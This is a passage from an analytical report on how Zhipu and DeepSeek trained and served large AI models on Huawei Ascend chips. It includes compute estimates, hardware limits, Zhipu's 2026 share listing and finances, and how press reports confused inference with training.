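Communication also caused delays. Training a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 144 gigabytes for the parameters, gradients and optimiser records alone, assuming the common figure of 16 bytes per parameter. One 910B has 64 gigabytes, so Zhipu had to divide even this fairly small model among several chips, or move data in and out of the host's memory. The chips also had to combine their gradients at each step and share image data. If all this work goes into a single queue, called a stream, calculations and transfers can't overlap, so each delays the other.

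The engineers gave communication and computation separate streams so both could run at once, and had the streams share one pool of memory. They also gave different groups of communicating chips their own streams so that one group's traffic wouldn't hold up another's. MindSpore reports that this made training 10% faster.

Developers do the same on Nvidia hardware, but Ascend chips of this generation need it more because their connections are slower. *MixServe* lists speeds of up to 480 gigabits per second between the chips in an Atlas 800T A2 server and up to 200 gigabits between servers. The Nvidia H20 servers in the same paper have up to 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) per second between chips, 15 times as much, and 400 gigabits between servers. The gap between chips may be smaller, because each Ascend chip connects directly to the seven others in its server and 480 gigabits could be the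 speed of one connection, while Nvidia's figure is the total for a chip. Chen and colleagues nonetheless count communication between cards among the 910B's shortcomings, along with its smaller and slower memory.

The third optimisation was fused operators, which each combine several operations into one. Fusion gives the host fewer operations to submit and lets the chip keep intermediate results close to the arithmetic units instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. This is particularly useful on a chip with limited memory bandwidth. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the 910B has a memory bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, compared with 2.0 for the A100 and 3.35 for the H800.

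MindSpore highlights an operator called COC, which combines calculation with communication. When several chips share one large matrix multiplication, each computes a part of it, and they then have to collect or add up the parts. COC overlaps much of this exchange with the arithmetic, typically by sending finished blocks while the chip calculates the next ones. The reported 15% gain is in communication efficiency, not training speed. If communication that did not overlap with calculation took up 30% of each step, making it 15% faster would shorten the step by only about 4%.

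According to Chen and colleagues, Huawei has to supply such operators itself because CANN covers the core functions but lacks many of the less common operations and the outside tools that have grown up around Nvidia's CUDA. The MindVL team found that CANN 8.0 was inefficient at convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image. They rewrote them as matrix multiplications, which gave the same results and suited the chip better.

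The notice gives all of MindSpore's gains in relative terms, with no absolute figure such as images per second. A 20% speed-up from better dispatch means the accelerators had been losing at least a sixth of their time to inefficient dispatch, but it does not show how the optimised system compared with an Nvidia cluster.

### How much computing the training needed

Zhipu did not disclose how many chips it used, how long they ran or what the training cost. As *Refining Words in Pictures* points out, this makes it hard to compare Huawei's efficiency with Nvidia's. It is still possible to estimate the size of the job, using a standard approximation:

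training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses each parameter in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token. Working backwards through the network to find the gradients takes about twice as many, or four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same rule and puts the main calculation the rule omits, the core of attention, at about 2% of the total for that model's pre-training.

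The generator has 9 billion parameters. The number of training tokens is unknown, so one trillion is an assumption:

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²² operations

The number of chips and their speed are assumptions too. If Zhipu used 1,000 chips (125 servers) and each chip sustained 96 trillion operations per second, the cluster would do 9.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and finish the job in 562,500 seconds, or about 6.5 days. A cluster of 100 chips would take about 65 days if it were equally efficient.

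The assumed speed is reasonable but slightly high. The 910B comes in several versions, and MindSpore did not say which one Zhipu had. Chen and colleagues list peaks of 400 trillion operations per second for the 910B1 and 376 trillion for the 910B2, while CSET gives 313 trillion for the 910B3 and 280 trillion for the 910B4. (*Ascend to Science* gives 294.9 trillion for a chip that looks like the 910B3, probably because it counts only the matrix units, while Huawei's peaks include the vector units.) The assumed 96 trillion is 24% of the highest peak and 34% of the lowest.

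No chip reaches its peak speed in real training. Beam's developers got 21% of peak from their Nvidia B300 chips during steady pre-training, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A B300 is far faster than a 910B and therefore harder to keep supplied with data, so a 910B could exceed 21%. If Zhipu had the slowest 910B and achieved 21%, each chip would have sustained about 59 trillion operations per second.

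The nearest comparison for the number of tokens is with models of similar size that read images. Chen and colleagues list training totals for these models, from 380 billion tokens for InternVL3.5-8B to more than 4.1 trillion for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhipu's own GLM-4.1V-9B used more than 2 trillion. Generating pictures is a different task, so this range is only a guide. If Zhipu trained only on pictures, one trillion tokens would correspond to somewhere between 235 million and 800 million of them, depending on their size. The table shows how the estimate for 1,000 chips changes.

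| Assumed training tokens | Operations | Days at 96 trillion per second per chip | Days at 59 trillion per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 trillion | 2.1 × 10²² | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | 6.5 | 11 |
| 2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 13 | 21 |
| 4.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 27 | 44 |

Even by the largest of these figures, Zhipu could have trained the generator in a few weeks on a cluster that many companies could afford. The real total would be higher, mainly because the formula leaves out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning.

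The estimate also leaves out the decoder, which may have needed more computing than the generator. Many diffusion networks divide a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 1,024-by-1,024 picture has 4,096 positions. The generator needs only about 1,280 tokens for the same picture. If the decoder uses squares of that size and both parts trained on the same number of these pictures, the 7-billion-parameter decoder would need about 2.5 times as many operations as the generator. The decoder, whose training hardware is unclear, could therefore account for most of the computing that went into GLM-Image after its starting point.

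GLM-4-9B-0414 raises a similar issue. If Zhipu pre-trained that model on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a small language model of its time, pre-training alone would have taken ten times as much computing as the assumed one trillion tokens of image training. Ascend chips would then have done about 9% of the total computing behind the generator, unless Zhipu also used them for the earlier model.

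Whatever the exact numbers, this training took far less computation than training a leading language model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* lists 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, a later Zhipu model. By the same formula, that is about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 127 times the estimate for GLM-Image's generator. The hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than two years to train GLM-5. Finishing in three months would take about 9,200 such chips running in parallel.

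## Zhipu's Hong Kong listing in January 2026

Zhipu spends far more on research and development than it earns in revenue. On 8 January 2026, six days before it released GLM-Image, the company listed its shares in Hong Kong to help cover the difference. Its listing documents and later results show that it rents most of its computing power.

### From Tsinghua to the Entity List

Zhipu began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Mo and Chen's *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. The company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* says that it was founded in June 2019 as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and that in March 2025 it took the English name under which it later listed, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Z.ai was originally the name of its online service. The company has since adopted it as its corporate name,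 according to Baader Trading.

Zhipu's main product is the GLM family of language models. Some customers, often public bodies with sensitive data, pay Zhipu to install a model on their own machines. Others send requests to Zhipu's servers through an API (a connection between programs) and pay for what they use. Zhipu also sells a coding subscription and makes AutoGLM, an agent that operates phone apps.

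The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. The department said the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* that Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would have no substantial effect, because it already had all the core technology it needed to develop models. But Zhipu still needs chips, and it acknowledged in its prospectus, dated 30 December 2025, that the designation restricts what it can buy.

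### The offering

Zhipu took the first formal step towards a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market in April 2025. According to Caixin Global (2026), it switched to Hong Kong by mid-December because the Chinese securities regulator had not responded to its proposal. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis of the prospectus, instead attributes the switch to Zhipu's wish to reach more overseas investors. However, in a notice before the listing, Zhipu, as Knowledge Atlas Technology, ruled out offering the shares to US persons. It cited the US rule on outbound investment, which is separate from the Entity List.

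Zhipu sold 37.4 million new shares, about 8.5% of the company, at HK$116.20 each. The sale raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) puts the valuation at about HK$51 billion (US$6.55 billion), which was roughly 64 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. The underwriters later used their option to take another 5.6 million shares, which brought the total raised to HK$5.0 billion, or 4.5 billion yuan.

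According to the prospectus, Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research and development of large models, and 10% each on its online platform, on partnerships and investments, and on working capital. None of these categories is specific to Chinese chips. The prospectus also reports a cash outflow of 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the money raised in the whole offering would have lasted about 14 months.

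Demand was strong but uneven. Orders from the Hong Kong public exceeded the shares available about 1,160 times over, and orders from international investors about 15 times over, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Zhipu had initially set aside only 5% of the offering for the Hong Kong public, which makes the first figure less remarkable. Caixin Global reported that some institutions stayed away because of the price. On the first day the shares rose 13.2% to HK$131.50, according to Cha's *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*. Investors were keener that morning on Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese designer of AI chips that listed the same day and opened 31.5% higher.

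### Rented computing

Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, including 1.15 billion on computing services, according to Caixin Global. Its revenue was 191 million yuan, about a sixth of what it spent on those services.

Some of Zhipu's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were of computing hardware, according to ChinaTalk, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud computing providers. Zhipu's accounts show that capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, mainly because the company moved from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service. At the end of 2025 it owed its computing suppliers 727 million yuan, slightly more than its revenue for the year. It lists disruption at these suppliers, or a change in their prices, among its principal risks.

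Renting chips probably reduces the Entity List's effect on Zhipu, since the cloud company buys the chips and Zhipu does not have to take delivery of them. Renting also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which chips Zhipu uses. ChinaTalk found that every cloud supplier on Zhipu's disclosed list was Chinese, but a Chinese cloud company can rent out Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's.

### Results in 2026

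Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times as high as a year earlier. The table shows its results in billions of yuan (about seven yuan to the US dollar).

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| of which API and online platform | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Gross profit | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
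| Research and development | 2.20 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.13 |
| Net loss | 2.96 | 4.72 | 2.36 | 2.07 |
| Adjusted net loss | 2.47 | 3.18 | 1.75 | 1.96 |

Zhipu's net loss fell in 2026, while its adjusted net loss grew by about 12%. Net loss had included a large accounting charge on early investors' special shares, which became ordinary equity when Zhipu listed. Adjusted net loss excludes that charge and share-based pay, so it is the better guide to the business.

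Almost all the growth came from the API, largely because coding tasks use so many tokens, as Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains. The share of revenue from installing models on customers' machines fell from 84.8% in the first half of 2025 to 13.5% a year later.

This also changed Zhipu's computing costs, because it now has to run the models itself. The API's gross margin was 24.6%, so providing the service cost about 620 million yuan in six months, compared with 29 million a year earlier. Computing presumably made up most of this cost. iFeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) reports that the cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, while usage had grown more than 40-fold. If both figures cover the same period, Zhipu's total inference bill rose roughly eightfold.

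Growth continued after June. Management said that the API platform had reached annualised revenue of US$1.6 billion by the end of August. This figure is August's revenue multiplied by 12, so it assumes that Zhipu can sustain that month's level for a year. The platform took in about US$133 million in August, nearly as much as the whole company had in the first half.

### The share price and GLM-Image

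The shares closed at HK$532 on 6 March, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). This was four times the first-day close. GLM-Image came out soon after trading began, but the price rise does not establish that investors were rewarding Zhipu for training on Huawei's chips.

Much else happened in those two months that could have moved the share price. Zhipu released GLM-5, a far more important product, in February. It also raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% that month and reported that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. Looking only at the days around 14 January would not help much, because the shares had traded for just four days before the release, too few to show how much they moved on an ordinary day, and Zhipu's rival MiniMax had listed on 9 January. So few of Zhipu's shares were on the market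 that modest buying could also have moved the price a long way.

Direct sales of GLM-Image cannot explain the rise in Zhipu's market value, which grew by about HK$179 billion (US$23 billion) between the first-day close and 6 March. At the launch price of $0.015 per image, selling a billion images would bring in only US$15 million. Investors could have taken the release as a sign that Zhipu would have enough computing power despite the sanctions. That would be a sensible reason to pay more for the shares, but it cannot be distinguished from enthusiasm about GLM-5 or AI companies generally using the share price alone.

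The largest gains came months later. The shares rose 26% on 18 June, to HK$2,094, and briefly reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, almost 26 times the offer price. By 31 August they had fallen 60% from that peak, to HK$1,195. Zhipu was then worth HK$556 billion, still more than ten times its value at the offering. Yicai's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reported that the shares rose to HK$1,230 by the lunch break the next day, after the half-year results.

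Zhipu used its high share price to raise more money. In July it offered 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, according to The Standard (2026), and said it expected to spend the proceeds partly on research and development. The sale raised about HK$31.4 billion (US$4 billion), according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, which implies a price at or near the bottom of the range. Zhipu still raised six times as much as in January while selling fewer than half as many shares. The money would cover more than six years of research and development at the early 2026 rate of spending.

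### Capital for Chinese chips, or publicity for shareholders

Zhipu raised about US$4.6 billion in seven months, so the Entity List clearly did not cut it off from capital. Public investors may therefore be letting a sanctioned company pay for Chinese computing, though whether they reward it for doing so is a separate question. Zhipu has not disclosed how much of its spending goes on Chinese chips. In its 2025 results, it promises to invest more in adapting its models to domestic chips, in response to a computing shortage that began in February 2026, but gives no sum.

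The evidence that shareholders reward the use of domestic chips is weaker. API revenue grew alongside the share price, and customers who pay by the token have little reason to care which chips produce their tokens. The reward is more likely to be indirect. When Zhipu has more customers than it can serve, any chip that runs its models well brings in revenue, and US rules restrict its access to Chinese chips the least.

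A more sceptical reading is that the listing gave Zhipu a commercial reason to present a modest training run as a national achievement. The run does look modest beside Zhipu's other spending. The estimates of training time for GLM-Image's generator range from 2.5 to 44 days on 1,000 chips. At US$2 per chip-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for its Nvidia chips, that would cost between US$0.1 million and US$2.1 million. The upper figure is little more than 1% of what Zhipu paid for research computing in the first half of 2025. Training the decoder and running experiments would add to the cost, but the total would probably still be small by comparison.

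Zhipu also had reasons to want good publicity that week. The underwriters' option to buy extra shares was probably still open on 14 January, since Zhipu issued those shares only on 4 February. Underwriters normally take up such an option in full only if the price stays above the offer price, and the extra shares were worth HK$652 million to Zhipu. Publicity about a model built using Chinese chips was also likely to appeal to public-sector customers. According to ChinaTalk, these customers, including telecoms companies that were mostly state-owned, provided 43% of Zhipu's revenue from installing models on customers' machines in the part of 2025 that the prospectus covers.

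Zhipu's motive does not show that it timed the release for investors, though. It had released GLM-4.7 in December and would release GLM-5 in February, so almost any listing date would have fallen close to a model release. The shares were already above the offer price, and Huawei, which announced GLM-Image jointly, had its own reasons to publicise it. Zhipu also did not emphasise GLM-Image once it had GLM-5 to report. The business review in its 31 March results describes GLM-5's adaptation to Chinese chips in some detail but does not mention GLM-Image.

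## GLM-5 and DeepSeek: leading models adapted to Chinese chips

Zhipu released GLM-5, its main language model, on 11 February 2026, four weeks after GLM-Image. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. It scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, higher than any earlier model with open weights. Many websites soon reported, without good evidence, that Zhipu had trained it on 100,000 Ascend chips, which would have been a far greater achievement than training GLM-Image. Zhipu did adapt the finished model to run on Chinese chips. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has also run its models on Ascend chips, but it has not shown that it can pre-train them there.

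### The 100,000-chip story

The technology blog Intelligibberish wrote on 22 February that Zhipu had trained GLM-5 with MindSpore on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips. It also put the number of active parameters at 44 billion instead of 40 billion. AI Productivity's *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* repeated the chip count and added that SMIC had made the chips. Zhipu gives no chip count in its technical report, *GLM-5*. The number is also suspiciously large, since about 9,200 such chips could have done the training in three months, and 100,000 in little more than a week.

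The claim that Zhipu used Ascend at all had appeared a few days earlier, on 16 February, in Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose byline names the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The site cited two other websites, WinBuzzer and DigitalApplied, and noted that the claim still needed independent confirmation. An article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, instead credited Reuters with reporting that Zhipu had trained GLM-5 "entirely on Huawei Ascend chips using the MindSpore framework".

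Reuters, citing a statement by Zhipu, had instead described GLM-5 as "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference", and named Huawei's Ascend and chips from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The wording is easy to misread, because developing a model normally means training it, which comes before inference. But the list of manufacturers only makes sense for inference. The four companies' chips each need different software, so splitting one training run among them would be extremely difficult, while separate copies of a finished model can easily run on each. Zhipu's technical report also lists all four among the platforms on which customers can deploy GLM-5.

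The words "entirely" and "MindSpore" are not in the Reuters sentence, but they match the announcement of GLM-Image a month earlier. The most likely explanation is that someone combined the two stories and other sites copied the result, although it is unclear who combined them first.

### Clues about GLM-5's training hardware

Zhipu does not name its training chips in the main text of the GLM-5 report. It often mentions GPUs, but this proves little, because it also refers to Ascend and rival Chinese chips as "Chinese GPU ecosystems". The report's account of reinforcement learning provides better evidence.

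GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation when a text has 200,000 tokens. Sparse attention adds a small network, the indexer, that quickly scores all the earlier tokens. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores.

During reinforcement learning, Zhipu's engineers tried several routines for picking those 2,048 tokens. Fast routines written in CUDA or TileLang, a language for programming accelerators, could pick different tokens from the same scores. With these routines, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps, so the engineers switched to a slightly slower PyTorch routine that always made the same selection. CUDA code normally runs only on Nvidia GPUs, so at least some of these experiments probably ran on Nvidia hardware.

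Zhipu also used an 8-bit number format called FP8 to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Nvidia's H100 has circuits for FP8 arithmetic, while the Ascend 910B and 910C lack them. This again suggests that Zhipu used Nvidia chips, at least for that part of the work.

Neither clue identifies the chips used to pre-train GLM-5, but Zhipu most likely relied largely on Nvidia's. A laboratory that post-trains on Nvidia hardware is unlikely to have used Ascend for the more demanding pre-training phase without saying so, especially after publicising GLM-Image so prominently.

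### Fitting GLM-5 onto one Ascend server

The report's separate section on Chinese chips covers only inference. Zhipu says it adapted GLM-5 to seven platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The section gives details only for Ascend, so it is hard to judge how well the model runs on the other six.

The first problem was memory. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5 takes up 1,488 gigabytes. Zhipu wanted it to fit on one Atlas 800T A3 server, which has about 1,024 gigabytes if it holds 16 dies with 64 gigabytes each. The solution was quantisation, which stores each parameter as a small whole number and gives each group of parameters a shared scale:

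parameter ≈ scale × whole number

A four-bit whole number can take 16 values, such as −8 to 7. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.35. A scale of 0.05 lets the 16 values span the whole group, and a parameter of 0.13 becomes 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, which is slightly wrong but usable. If the group also contains an outlier of 3.5, the scale has to be 0.5, and 0.13 rounds to zero.

Zhipu used a method called QuaRot to reduce this problem. It multiplies the layer's input *x* by a rotation matrix *R* and the parameters *W* by the inverse of that matrix:

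(*xR*)(*R*⁻¹*W*) = *xW*

The result is mathematically the same, but the rotation spreads an outlier across many numbers, so no single one forces the scale up.

The engineers used eight bits for the attention layers and the other parts that process every token, and four bits for the experts. Data passing through the model has eight bits throughout. Only 8 of the 256 experts work on any one token, which makes it possible to estimate how much memory this saves. If the experts have *E* billion parameters and the rest of the model has *N* billion, then:

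*E* + *N* = 744

(8/256) × *E* + *N* = 40

The experts contain about 727 billion parameters and the rest of the model 17 billion. At half a byte for each expert parameter and one byte for each of the others, the parameters need roughly 380 gigabytes. Using eight bits throughout would have taken 744 gigabytes, which would also have fitted but left much less room for users' conversations. Smaller parameters also reduce the data read for each token, which helps on chips with limited memory bandwidth.

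Rounding to four bits can make a model less accurate. Zhipu simulated the rounding while fine-tuning GLM-5 on worked examples, so the model learned to work despite rounding errors.

The second part of the adaptation was a set of fused operators for attention. One combines the indexer's scoring and selection, so the chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time. Another fetches the selected tokens while it computes attention over them. A third replaces 13 small preparatory operations with one. The chip has separate units for matrix multiplication and for other arithmetic, and this operator keeps both busy.

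The engineers also changed the scheduling. After the accelerator produces a token, the server's ordinary processor needs a copy of it before it can manage the next step. If the accelerator waits for each copy, it sits idle thousands of times while generating a long answer. Asynchronous scheduling prepares the next step while the token is being copied.

GLM-5 can also draft several tokens ahead and check them together, which lets the chip read the parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. In a test that Zhipu ran with four drafting steps, the model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time.

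Before training began, Zhipu chose to use a third fewer attention heads and make each one larger. Attention heads are parallel units that each detect different relationships in the text. Zhipu believed that DeepSeek had chosen the number of heads in DeepSeek-V3 to suit Nvidia's H800, and that this number was wrong for other hardware. Zhipu's change left the computation needed for training the same but reduced the computation needed to write an answer. A laboratory can therefore design a model with other chips in mind and still train it on Nvidia's.

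Zhipu says that one Chinese server running GLM-5 performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves deployment costs for long texts. Zhipu gives no speeds, and "dual-GPU" could mean two chips or two machines. If it means two chips, the result is not very impressive, because it takes a whole Ascend server to match them.

### DeepSeek's failed training run

According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, press reports in August 2025 said DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and kept Ascend for inference.

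This is a press account with no technical report to support it, so it is unclear how many chips DeepSeek used or how far the runs got. The three causes are plausible, though, because training needs all the chips to stay synchronized, while inference does not.

The failure also concerned the hardware and software of 2025, so it does not establish a permanent limit on Ascend. Huawei and its partners later trained a much larger DeepSeek model for a short time.

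### What is known about V4's training

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released previews of V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash. It pre-trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to Quartz (2026).

Reports conflict on how Huawei's chips were used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei, not DeepSeek, made the statement, and that it covered only part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Quartz likewise reported that the split of work between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown.

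An unnamed senior Trump administration official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite US export controls. Reuters could not find out how the official knew. The official and Huawei could both be right, since "part of Flash's training" might mean a short post-training stage, with the rest done on Nvidia chips. Huawei's statement does not imply that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on Ascend.

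DeepSeek's technical report adds less than some coverage suggested. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), a page from the Hangzhou city government, notes that DeepSeek presented Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips in the same validation framework for the first time. DeepSeek used it to validate a scheme for expert parallelism, which places a model's experts on different chips and sends each token to the ones it needs. The scheme divides this work into small portions, so some tokens can travel between chips while the chips process others.

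According to a passage that Hacker News commenter nsoonhui attributed to the report, the scheme made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and tasks where delay matters most up to 1.96 times as fast. The commenter got the passage from DeepSeek's chatbot and had not checked it. Even if the figures are accurate, they concern inference and the generation of answers during reinforcement learning, so they do not show that DeepSeek pre-trained a model on Ascend.

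DeepSeek's preparation for inference is better documented. Reuters reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei a pre-release version of V4, so Huawei had several weeks to optimise its software. According to TrendForce, a market research company, three generations of Ascend hardware and chips from Cambricon supported both V4 models on the day of release. Chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically taken months to support a new model. Early access removed this disadvantage, though it required no change to DeepSeek's training.

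### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend

In June 2026 a group that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, cited a social media post by the Shenzhen government in reporting that the group used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips. Huawei's partners were three research bodies in Shenzhen: the Loop Area Institute, the Research Institute of Big Data and the local campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. The group updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, whereas many developers train only a small set of added parameters.

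Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement gave no benchmarks, duration, measure of efficiency or comparison with Nvidia. DeepSeek had not commented. Anyone could attempt this work after downloading the weights, so it shows what Huawei's group could do but not how DeepSeek trains its own models.

*SLAI T-Rex*, a July technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, filled some of these gaps. It probably documents the same project, since it describes the same kind of work on the same model and chip. The team measured efficiency as the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that went into the model's own calculations. An existing open-source recipe for Ascend achieved 11.67%, and the team raised this to 34.22%. If the 910C's peak is about 758 trillion operations per second, each chip's useful speed rose from roughly 90 trillion operations per second to 260 trillion.

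Before these improvements, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Sending tokens to experts accounted for only 14.5% of the communication, because the system's fast network handled it well. Most of the rest came from dividing the model among many dies. Each die has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so a simple arrangement required splitting each layer's matrices four ways and combining the partial results every time. The team managed to split the attention layers only two ways.

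Memory was a problem throughout. At the commonly used estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, training V4-Pro takes 25.6 terabytes, which would fill 400 dies before they stored any intermediate results. To free up space, the team moved the optimiser's records of past adjustments to the memory of the servers' ordinary processors. While a chip updated one portion of the parameters, the system loaded the records for the next portion and moved the previous portion's records back.

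The team also had to improve the software for individual operations. The sparse-attention routines took about a quarter of the computing time, mostly because the chips were waiting for data and calculating where it was stored. One training step involved more than 200,000 operations, many of them tiny. The engineers fused some of these and built an AI agent called AuraKernel to rewrite others. The agent made the slowest attention routine about 1.2 times as fast and one normalisation routine almost 12 times as fast. If agents can do this reliably, Huawei's shortage of mature software may matter less.

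The training focused narrowly on operations research, which here means turning a written planning problem into equations and code that a solver can use. In one staffing problem, the original V4-Flash allowed fractions of workers and got 28,125, but the correct answer with whole workers was 28,250. Training on the chips raised V4-Pro's average score on four tests of such problems from 70.16% to 77.33%.

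The scale was still tiny compared with pre-training. The team's documented stability test, on V4-Flash, ran for 800 steps with 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens in each:

800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 839 million tokens

DeepSeek had pre-trained the model on at least 38,000 times as many. A system can complete a run of this length and still fail repeatedly over weeks of pre-training.

That test may also have used fewer chips than the reported number suggests. The team counted 128 Ascend 910C units with 64 gigabytes of memory each, but a packaged 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes. The team seems to have counted dies, in which case the run used 64 packaged chips. The "1,000 chips" in the Shenzhen government's announcement could be ambiguous in the same way.

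### DeepInfer and the December figures

The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can serve a leading model came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek released the code that it uses in production on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other companies can use and modify this code under the Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek added it to DeepInfer, the software that it uses to run its models for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the company first released DeepInfer on 20 October, for both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

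DeepSeek also published measurements from its live service. The median time from a request to the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens per second (叶, 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). These speeds would be fast on any hardware, given that the average request had about 98,000 input tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

The figures are for V4.1 Flash, a model from DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper series, running on systems of 128 cards. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950DT, which is a generation newer than the 910C. The measurements cover two hours on 1 December, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026).

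The 277 milliseconds also depend heavily on caching. When a model reads text, it produces intermediate results that the operator can save. A coding agent sends almost the same conversation again with every request, so the system can reuse the saved results and read only the new part. HardverFokusz's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reports that DeepSeek found 97.2% of input in its cache, and could keep saved results for more than 72 hours after a user's last activity. If the rate applies to tokens, an average request had only about 2,700 new ones:

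98,000 × (1 − 0.972) ≈ 2,700

A user who submitted a new 98,000-token document would wait much longer. The figure is still representative of DeepSeek's real traffic, because such services normally use caching.

DeepSeek compared the Ascend system with a rival product it did not name. HardverFokusz reports the results, with processing speeds apparently in tokens per second.

| Measure | Ascend | Unnamed rival |
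|---|---|---|
| Reading input, per card | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Writing answers, per card | 7,409 | 17,840 |
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

Users would hardly notice the difference of 72 milliseconds, but DeepSeek would get less capacity from each Ascend card, because the rival card read input three times as fast and wrote answers 2.4 times as fast. An Ascend card can match the rival's revenue per yuan spent only if it costs less than about 37% as much to own and run. DeepSeek's statement that Ascend has reached the world's first tier in latency and economy is therefore reasonable for latency, but whether it holds for economy depends on prices that DeepSeek did not publish. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind, according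 to HardverFokusz.

The release shows that the Ascend service works with real customers at large scale, which is much stronger evidence than launch-day support for a model. But DeepSeek did not disclose what share of its traffic runs on Ascend, so it is unclear whether it could serve all its users without Nvidia.

Some commentary again confused inference with training. Chu quotes a technology commentator who presented the service as an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips". DeepInfer does not train models, and DeepSeek did not say it had trained V4.1 Flash on Ascend.

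### Why inference moved first

Inference needs much less hardware than training. Zhipu could fit the quantised GLM-5 into about 380 gigabytes on one server. Training all its parameters at 16 bytes each would take 11.9 terabytes, about 31 times as much, and would fill the memory of 12 such servers before they stored any intermediate results. Those servers would also have to exchange results at every step, and the V4-Pro team initially lost half its chips' time to such exchanges.

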